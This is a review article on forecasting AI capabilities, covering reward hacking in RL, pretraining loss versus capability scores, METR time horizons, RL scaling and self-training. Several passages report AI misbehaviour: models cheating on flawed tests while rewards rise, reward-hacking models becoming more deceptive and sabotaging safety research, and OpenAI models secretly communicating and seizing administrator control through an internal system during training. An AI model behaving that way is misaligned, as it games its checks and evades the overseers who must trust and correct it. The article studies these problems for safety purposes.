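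Other experiments have found less hacking than expected. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to exploit flawed programming tests very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for exploits. There is also no clear trend among the most advanced models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more and a third that found the opposite. In each of the first two, one company's models were an exception.

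Errors in the checker can also produce a threshold. In the theory of *Rate or Fate?*, accuracy rises towards 100 percent if the checker accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, and falls towards zero if it accepts a smaller share. A checker that accepts 51 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones would therefore still improve the model, though very slowly, but swapping the two figures would make accuracy fall instead.

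That theory treats the error rates as fixed, but a model can learn which wrong answers the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), random checking errors mostly just delayed learning. When the checker consistently accepted answers that were only approximately right, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, and learning stalled. With another consistent error, the true reward collapsed to near zero.

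### Can researchers predict when hacking will take over?

An abrupt change can still be predictable. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 RL runs on programming problems with known loopholes. They defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. The rate of hacking before training did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more at the start reached it later. Learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem all affected the onset. Making more attempts is a remedy for too few successes, but it could also bring the onset forward, because the model was more likely to find a rare hack.

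Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or fail each problem, and how success on one problem affects the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight kinds of run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Its typical error for the median onset was 11.3 percent. Estimates from five real runs of each kind were off by 23.5 percent because repeated runs varied so much. They also used the simulator to choose problem orderings that delayed hacking by 96.6 percent on average.

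This is a real forecast from small runs to larger ones, and it predicts a change that an ordinary smooth curve would miss. But the small runs used the same problems and loopholes as the large ones, and the researchers already had a program that could recognise each hack. The result is evidence that the onset of a known hack can be predicted when the problems and loopholes stay the same. It doesn't provide a way to forecast when a hack that nobody has thought of will appear.

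### What a smooth average can hide

In RL, as in pretraining, a smooth average can hide a sudden change in one skill. If 1 percent of the test problems depend on a skill and the model suddenly masters it, the average rises by only one percentage point. In Khatri and colleagues' identical runs, the fitted ceilings differed by more than that, so the change could be mistaken for noise. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend separately tracking the problems that strong models never solve.

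Cheating is harder to spot in an average score, because a successful hack counts as a success. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, the reward kept rising while the share of puzzles the models actually solved collapsed. A smooth reward curve could therefore hide a complete change in what the model was doing.

Average performance across a broad mix of tasks may be good enough for a developer who only wants to know how useful the next model will be on them. It is a poor guide when one ability is enough to cause serious harm, or when a behaviour can become common between one safety test and the next. If cheating rises from near zero to half of all attempts in 20 training steps, a developer who tests every 100 steps may miss the increase while it is happening. Frequent tests with many attempts could reveal a rate climbing from 0.01 to 0.1 percent, which would look flat on an ordinary chart.

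Learning to cheat on one task can also lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. Rogero describes experiments at Anthropic in which models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* has since reproduced some of this misbehaviour with open models.

Developers may also have no test for the behaviour that matters. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the flaws and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

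## Did reinforcement learning break the link between pretraining and frontier capability?

Reinforcement learning weakened the link but did not break it. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models from 2024 and 2025 with almost the same pretraining loss but very different capability scores, so loss alone can't explain how frontier models improved in those years. Models with lower loss still tend to be more capable when their later training is similar. Capability also rose faster once reasoning models arrived, and a trend line fitted to earlier models would have badly underestimated them.

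### Similar loss, different scores

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their best models, but OpenAI did so on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, presents some of these losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Company | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
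| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses can be compared only within a company, because each company measures them on its own code (*Anthropic の研究*, on the Japanese site oaoage, 2026).

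GPT-4o answers without a long chain of thought, while o1 and o3 are reasoning models. All three have almost identical losses, which suggests they were built from the same pretrained model or close relatives, yet o3 scores 22 AECI points higher than GPT-4o. On Epoch AI's index, five points originally meant roughly a doubling in task length. If an AECI point represents about the same gain, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times longer than GPT-4o can.

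Pretraining still mattered in this period. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. But o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 despite having a higher loss. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

The models rank in the same order on the public index, where Epoch AI scored GPT-4o at 128.3, GPT-4.5 at 137.2, o1 at 142.3 and o3 at 146.8. The error ranges for GPT-4.5 (131.4 to 139.3) and o3 (143.9 to 148.9) don't overlap, so the gap between them is unlikely to be due to chance. The small gain from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is much less certain, because the range for the later model runs from 129.0 to 139.1.

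These gaps reflect more than the effect of RL, because reasoning models also use more inference compute, the computing power a model uses while answering. Some of o3's lead over GPT-4o therefore comes from thinking for longer. RL made the longer thinking useful, but users have to pay for it with every answer.

Measurement problems could also distort the losses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) is concerned that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total error of 900. The loss per token is 0.90 if the tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 if it splits the file into 900 longer ones. A change of tokenizer could therefore hide a real improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.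 The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's whole curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gaps in the table, since Anthropic's Sonnet models follow the same pattern on different data.

The link between loss and capability looks stronger in more recent models. 机器之心 gives the loss and AECI score of seven Anthropic models from 2026, three of them unreleased. The losses range from 0.250 to 0.225 and the scores from 169.9 to 186.3. Models with lower loss have higher scores, with one exception. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but a slightly lower score (175.8 compared with 177.4). This is weaker evidence for the link than it looks, because Anthropic was improving its pretraining and its RL over the same months, so loss and AECI would have improved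 together even if neither affected the other.

### Does later training only harness what pretraining creates?

The two companies published their figures as part of an argument about how to slow AI development if it becomes dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that later methods are "mostly *harnessing*" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. On this view, RL taught o1 and o3 to use abilities that pretraining had already given them. Raschka (2026) similarly argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training gives it access to that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows.

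Pachocki therefore wants companies to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress. Companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. According to 机器之心, Pachocki favors loss because it sums up broad ability in one number, saturates less easily than a benchmark, might give warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and is available before the RL stage begins.

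OpenAI also links levels of loss to achievements. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70. But it matched the earlier levels to abilities only after the models existed. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast has the same weakness, since it does not specify what the model will be able to do.

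Anthropic's reply came from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, mainly because loss misses the gains from RL, as the OpenAI and Sonnet figures illustrate.

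Companies could also game a limit on loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could make its measured loss look worse without weakening the final model. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or test the model on data in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure would do the company almost no harm. Lowering a score such as ECI is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

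Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would push companies towards more RL. They could pretrain a smaller model and train it much harder afterwards, or even move some next-token prediction into the RL stage. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments and a flaw in the reward of even one can teach a model to chase scores.

Anthropic's evidence for this last point is thin. The company compared four models that went through later training at about the same time, using an automated audit that scores misaligned behaviour (lower is better). The smallest model scored 3.19, the next two 3.10 and 2.79, and the largest, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may partly explain its good behaviour. Kaplan acknowledges that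 the evidence is preliminary.

Both sides make concessions. Pachocki's limits would use other measurements besides loss, and OpenAI accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Loss therefore can't measure the kind of improvement that separates o1 from GPT-4o. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. He thinks developers can offset this by using stronger pretrained models as monitors.

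Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to employees' would check unreleased models.

Pachocki and Kaplan could both be right, the first about where ability comes from and the second about forecasting. If RL only harnesses ability that pretraining creates, a forecaster still needs to know how much of that ability developers have already harnessed, and loss does not measure that. At a loss of 0.904, GPT-4o and o1 differ by 15 points. This explanation also fits the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, in which pretraining loss predicted scores after RL when the recipe and the puzzles stayed the same.

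The capability gained for a given drop in loss has also fallen. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Since early 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 to 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), but 机器之心 reports that growth in ECI did not speed up as much. Using the ratio of capability gain to loss reduction from either period to forecast the other would have produced a large error.

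### When did the capability trend bend?

Loss figures cover only two companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether frontier progress as a whole changed pace. It compared eight possible curves on four measures of capability over time: ECI, METR's task lengths, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code under tight restrictions.

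The simplest curve was a single straight line, which means constant progress. Another consisted of two separate lines:

y = a₁ + b₁t for models without long reasoning

y = a₂ + b₂t for reasoning models

where y is capability, t is time, and the other letters are fitted constants. This version allows both a jump (a different starting level) and a change of slope. A third option was a line with a single bend. The remaining five were curves that keep getting steeper, the most extreme of which reaches infinity at a finite date.

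A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data better than a rigid one, so Epoch AI tested how well each predicted later results. For ECI, it first fitted every curve to the scores available by June 2024 and compared the forecasts with later scores. It then added the next model to the data, refitted the curves and forecast again, repeating this until no models were left (a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation). The main test was the root-mean-square error over the following six months, which gives large misses extra weight. For example, errors of 1 and 7 points count as an average error of 5, not 4.

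On three of the four measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI still found this acceleration when it left out observations and when it prepared the data in four different ways, such as counting only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. But several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the analysis can't rule out that progress was still accelerating.

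Epoch AI's separate analysis of ECI, which found progress 90 percent faster after the break, dates the change to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Those models could still have caused the change, because a fit that allows a bend but no jump will tend to put the bend where the old and new trend lines meet, which can be before the models arrived. Suppose the old line rises by 8 points a year and the new one by 15, and the new models arrive in September with a jump of 3 points. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one about five months earlier, in April. The first reasoning models scored 135 and 136, compared with a previous best of 132, a jump small enough that the record can look like a change of slope alone.

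Extending the old trend in Epoch AI's scores gives forecasts that were too low for o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best score rose from 118.6 with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 132.3 with Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, or about 6.3 points a year. A line through those two points gives 135.9 for December 2024, about 6 points below o1's score of 142.3. For November 2025 it gives 141.6, about 12 points below Gemini 3 Pro's score of 154.0.

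### Was reinforcement learning the cause?

The timing suggests that reasoning models caused the change in trend, but within a few months companies also used more RL, gave models more inference compute and began to produce models that write out long chains of thought. Epoch AI could not separate the effects of these changes because the same models tended to have all of them. The two-line fit shows that reasoning models followed a different trend, but not how much of the difference would remain if every model used the same number of tokens to answer.

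WeirdML is a partial test because it limits what a model can do with extra effort. Models get only five chances to submit working code and have no outside tools. A single straight line predicted these scores best, with no sign of a break. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted settings. If so, the acceleration may be specific to the kinds of work companies train models to do. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a moderate change could easily have gone undetected.

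The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. METR's results from November 2026 support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a test in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

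### METR's time-horizon trend

METR's measure deserves a closer look because so many forecasts rely on it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve of roughly this form:

p = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

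Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, β is a constant and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in ECI. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.7, the model should complete about 80 percent of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

Horizons have risen in a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale for years, but the line became steeper. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. This means yearly growth rose from a factor of 3.3 to a factor of 6.5. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that a large increase in RL might produce a much bigger leap, with models reaching eight hours by August 2025, but they didn't, and he saw no very large jumps. Heavy RL therefore changed the slope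 of this trend without making it erratic.

The change of slope is measured in time horizons, which depend on rough estimates of human working time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests what happens when those estimates are wrong. A plausible systematic error would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent in the tests. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line without changing its slope. Only an error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR's testers on the hardest tasks were also its most skilled, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

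A more basic problem is that equal ratios of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming equal steps. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with time outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. If frontier models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range before the trend break, the chart exaggerates the earlier pace and understates how much progress sped up afterwards.

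The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, already above the long-run trend. Soon afterwards, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026), Cotra called her forecasts much too conservative. But METR had too few very long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, and the error range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since January, while the high end would far exceed her optimistic forecast of 40 hours for December.

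METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. It titled its November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

### Ord's argument that the gains are temporary

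Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that the new slope from RL depends on something that will soon run out, which would make it of little use for forecasting. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published when it introduced o1, both showing scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while the same increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

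On a logarithmic scale, the line for RL compute is roughly half as steep as the line for inference compute. Ord concludes that RL compute must grow about 10,000 times to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute. A literal reading of the first chart gives a figure closer to 4,000, but a later OpenAI chart fits Ord's estimate well. It shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across the training of o1 and o3.

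Ord then compares o1 with o3, which had about ten times as much RL. By his rule, the extra RL should help about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's charts show a gap of about that size. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar, but it is weaker support for the rule because Ord doesn't know how much RL GPT-5 received and infers a tenfold increase partly from the result.

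Companies could afford such poor returns because they started with very little RL. The cost of another tenfold increase depends on how large RL already is compared with pretraining:

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Growth in total training compute if RL grows tenfold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The first increases in RL compute add little to the total cost of training. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, which puts it in the third row. Ord thought other companies were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more RL, and then the end of cheap RL scaling. Further gains would have to come mainly from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer rather than being a one-time training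 expense.

He also estimated that it would take a million times more RL compute for RL alone to match one of the big steps in pretraining, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre with five new data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity.

### Objections to Ord's estimate

The figure of one million is fragile because Ord gets it by combining two rough conversions. He treats 100 times more training compute as worth 1,000 times more inference compute, or 1.5 factors of ten in inference for each one in training. He then takes RL compute to need two factors of ten to match each one in inference. Multiplying 1.5 by 2 gives 3, so a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute corresponds to a 100³, or millionfold, increase in RL compute. If the true numbers were 1.2 and 1.5, the increase would be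 about 4,000-fold. One of the two sources for the first conversion is Jones's work on the board game Hex, which may be a poor guide to language models.

The estimate of 10,000 is better supported, but it comes from one company's charts and mostly from one competition. Khatri and colleagues found that results depend heavily on the RL recipe, so a slope measured with OpenAI's 2024 methods may not apply to later ones. Ord also calculates progress as if it came only from adding compute to the same method, but developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation.

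Ord connects the shallow slope to how little a model learns from each RL attempt, since a long answer may receive only one score. But this doesn't fully explain the slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, the curve would shift right on a logarithmic scale but keep the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, efficiency has to keep falling as training goes on.

Longer answers could account for part of the poor scaling. If the length of an answer grows in proportion to the number of training steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. If the score rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute. Developers can limit how long answers become, which might improve the scaling.

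Another objection is that a weaker model can match a stronger one by thinking for longer, but only within some range, after which its score levels off. If RL raises the score at which this happens, comparing the slopes of the two lines underestimates RL's value. Ord partly accepts this point. In his analysis of Claude 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, and RL made such long chains useful. But he argues that users still have to pay for them.

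### Did progress slow down in 2026?

Overall progress did not slow. Others had also expected METR's trend to return to its old pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training budgets. Instead, by March 2026, Cotra's forecast for the whole year looked too low. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on AECI, 27 points more than o3 scored at its release in April 2025. That is about 17 points a year, compared with 6 a year on Epoch AI's similar scale before reasoning models.

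This counts against forecasts of a general slowdown, but it is weaker evidence about Ord's estimate of how much compute RL needs. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between GPT-4o and o3, then fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Returns to RL may have shrunk as Ord expected while better pretraining made up for it. No company has published enough about its RL compute to settle the question.

There is some evidence that frontier progress needed less compute than Ord assumed. According to 机器之心, Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Ord estimated that pretraining the OpenAI models he studied took about 10^25. Even if Anthropic had used nearly 10^26 operations for RL alone, that would be only about ten times Ord's pretraining figure. These models' gains therefore can't have come from raising RL compute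 to thousands of times the pretraining level. Kaplan attributes them mainly to better algorithms, which Ord holds fixed in his cost estimates.

After the break in 2024, frontier scores soon rose far above the old trend line, but a forecaster who waited for the first reasoning models could have drawn a useful new line quite soon. A straight line through the scores of o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025 gives 153.4 for November 2025, less than a point below Gemini 3 Pro's actual score. The record-setting models between o1 and GPT-5 also fall within two points of that line. Progress after the break was again close to linear, at about twice the old rate. However, this forecast reached only three months ahead, and frontier scores had risen above the new trend by late 2026.

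## What happens when models learn from data they generate?

Models that learn from data they generate usually improve for a few rounds, but then the gains tend to level off and sometimes reverse. Progress can last longer when an exact checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, decides which answers are right. Researchers have fitted smooth curves to a few systems of this kind, but they needed data from the self-training runs. Pretraining compute has only partly predicted how much a model can teach itself.

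Developers can use self-generated data in several ways. They can train a new model on unchecked text from an older one. They can have a model write many answers and train it on those that pass some check. Or they can use self-play, in which a model writes the problems as well as the answers. AlphaZero-style agents also learn by self-play, but their game has fixed rules, whereas a language model can invent problems that are trivial, repetitive or impossible.

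### Model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) drew attention to model collapse, which can happen when nobody checks the generated text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises their work as showing that models gradually lose information about the real data when they train on generated data round after round.

When a model trained on human text generates a sample of text and the next model trains only on that sample, some rare facts and expressions will be missing by chance. The second model can't learn them, so it won't include them in the text it writes for the third. Mistakes also carry over from each model to the next.

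Suppose an expression occurs in 1 of every 10,000 documents, and each model writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. If each model reproduces, on average, the frequencies in its own training data, the expression has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round and about a 73 percent chance of disappearing by the fifth. An expression that occurs in 1 of every 100 documents is almost certain to survive all five rounds. Collapse therefore begins with rare material, which an ordinary test may hardly cover.

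In Michaud and colleagues' quantization model, loss keeps falling only as long as there are rarer skills left to learn, so training on text without the rare material would end that progress early. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), theoretical work predicts that test performance will depart from the usual scaling laws and stop improving once enough of the training data is synthetic.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), the best-known reply, found that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example above, the expression would remain in the human documents, so every later model could still learn it.

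Later findings are mixed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that stability depends on keeping enough real data in the mix. *Context Collapse* describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can halt progress. These results don't necessarily contradict the reply, which was mainly about whether errors grow without limit. Errors could stay bounded but stop shrinking as developers add data. Researchers have used "model collapse" for both problems and for several others.

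In practice, synthetic text can also help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of large-scale pretraining and found that mixing the right kind of synthetic text with natural text could bring substantial benefits, but textbook-style synthetic text showed patterns like those of collapse. A scaling law fitted to human text may therefore fail for a new mixture, and the direction of its error depends on the kind and amount of synthetic text.

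### The generation–verification gap

Checking the answers before training on them can prevent collapse, but the checker is often the model itself. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, examined when this works. They define the generation–verification gap as

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time. When it judges its own answers, it accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. About 57 percent of the accepted answers are then right, a gap of 17 percentage points over the model's original accuracy, and training on them can raise its accuracy by about that much. If the model accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero and training on the accepted answers would not improve its accuracy. This is often stated as a rule that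 a model can improve itself only to the extent that it judges answers better than it produces them.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and tested whether the models could improve their accuracy by filtering their own answers. On some tasks, filtering didn't help. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was right 41 percent of the time on factual questions, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the correct answer either.

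Sudoku should be much better suited to self-improvement, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. Yet on 4×4 puzzles, Qwen-2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had gaps of almost zero. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 9 percent of the puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. There was no reason to expect a gap that large from the results of the three smaller models.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar threshold on a logic puzzle. A 1-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 7.8 to 8.4 percent, while a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose by 31 percent relative to its starting value. A model apparently needed to solve about 30 percent of the puzzles before its own verdicts were reliable enough to learn from.

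### Does pretraining compute predict the gap?

Song and colleagues also compared the gap with pretraining compute, which makes their study a rare direct test of prediction across regimes. They used a second measure, the relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all answers)

On mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute when models reasoned about each answer before scoring it. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relation is linear, with a different slope for each model family. Some other ways of checking answers did not produce the trend.

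The gap itself, which determines how many points a model gains, showed no such trend. In one set of results with the same scoring method, Qwen-2 models of 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters had gaps of 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points. This is probably because larger models have fewer mistakes to correct. For example, if the relative gap doubles from 10 to 20 percent while the error rate falls from 60 to 20 percent, the gain shrinks from about 6 points to 4. Larger models' mistakes are also harder to spot. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the strength of the checker and shrank with the strength of the model that wrote the answers.

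Pretraining curves therefore give some information about only one factor in the gain from self-training, and only on suitable tasks with suitable checking. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the slopes may not apply to current models.

More pretraining compute also did little to prolong improvement. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on their own filtered answers. At every size, the gain from filtering fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. With training, they solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer when allowed many attempts, so their answers had become less varied. The models may have failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on common wrong ones.

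### Self-play with an exact checker

Filtering still requires a supply of problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the model also creates the problems. It writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out one of these three from the other two, for example the output from the program and the input. Running the code checks whether the answer is right.

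The model earns one reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones. If it solves a proposed problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing that problem is 1 − s, or zero if s is 0 or 1. The highest proposal rewards therefore go to problems the model can solve, but only rarely. The researchers supplied no problems apart from one trivial example program, which they considered optional.

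Three programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively, on outside tests of programming and mathematics. The two larger models started with almost the same average score, about 40, so their starting scores did not indicate which would gain more. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3-billion-parameter model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps.

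However, an exact checker doesn't measure whether a problem is worth solving. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for about 200 rounds on theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model tried to prove 3,323 target theorems. For each unsolved target, a second copy wrote an easier, related theorem for practice. When its reward depended only on difficulty, the second copy increasingly wrote long, convoluted statements, most of them chains of alternatives joined by "or". The proofs were valid, but practising on such statements helped less with proving the targets.

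Bailey and colleagues reduced this problem with a third copy, called the Guide, which scored each practice theorem for relevance and clarity. With the Guide, self-play solved nearly 10 percent of the 1,346 targets that ordinary RL had never solved. The model also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter version did with four attempts per target. That comparison favors the smaller model, which made 1,600 attempts at each target over 200 rounds.

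### Self-play without an exact checker

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system in which a Challenger writes mathematics questions and a Solver answers each one ten times. The system counts the most common answer as correct, without using code execution or proof checking. The Challenger earns the highest reward when about half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, and it is penalized for repeating itself. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers matched the most common one.

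The table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of majority answers that a stronger model judged to be right.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Majority answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the score fell in the fourth. Larger models improved for more rounds than a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which peaked after one. Wrong majority answers do not fully explain the decline, because the small model started getting worse when about 71 percent of its majority answers were still right.

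In October 2026, Li, Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions* and found a much larger drop. On their version of the tests, the score rose from 46.2 to 49.1 in round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten, far below where the model had started. By then, the majority answer was right for only 2 percent of the valid questions they sampled.

Many of the other questions had no valid answer, because they lacked information or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5 percent in round one to 39.5 percent in round five. Only 28 percent of the questions that passed the agreement filter in round five were valid, although R-Zero's designers expected the filter to remove bad questions. A question with no right answer may well produce the moderate disagreement that the filter selects for. The questions also became repetitive, and three types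 made up about 60 percent of a sample from round five.

Li and colleagues tested whether invalid questions were hurting performance by training one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with the invalid questions repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, compared with 46.5 for the other.

The paper's own system, R-Quest, teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions and compares each new question with eight others to catch repeats. R-Quest prevented the collapse but did not restore rapid growth. Its score reached 51.6 within the first five rounds and peaked at 51.9 in round ten. The system also had some outside help, since a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the questions used to prepare the Solver. That preparation alone raised the score by less than a point.

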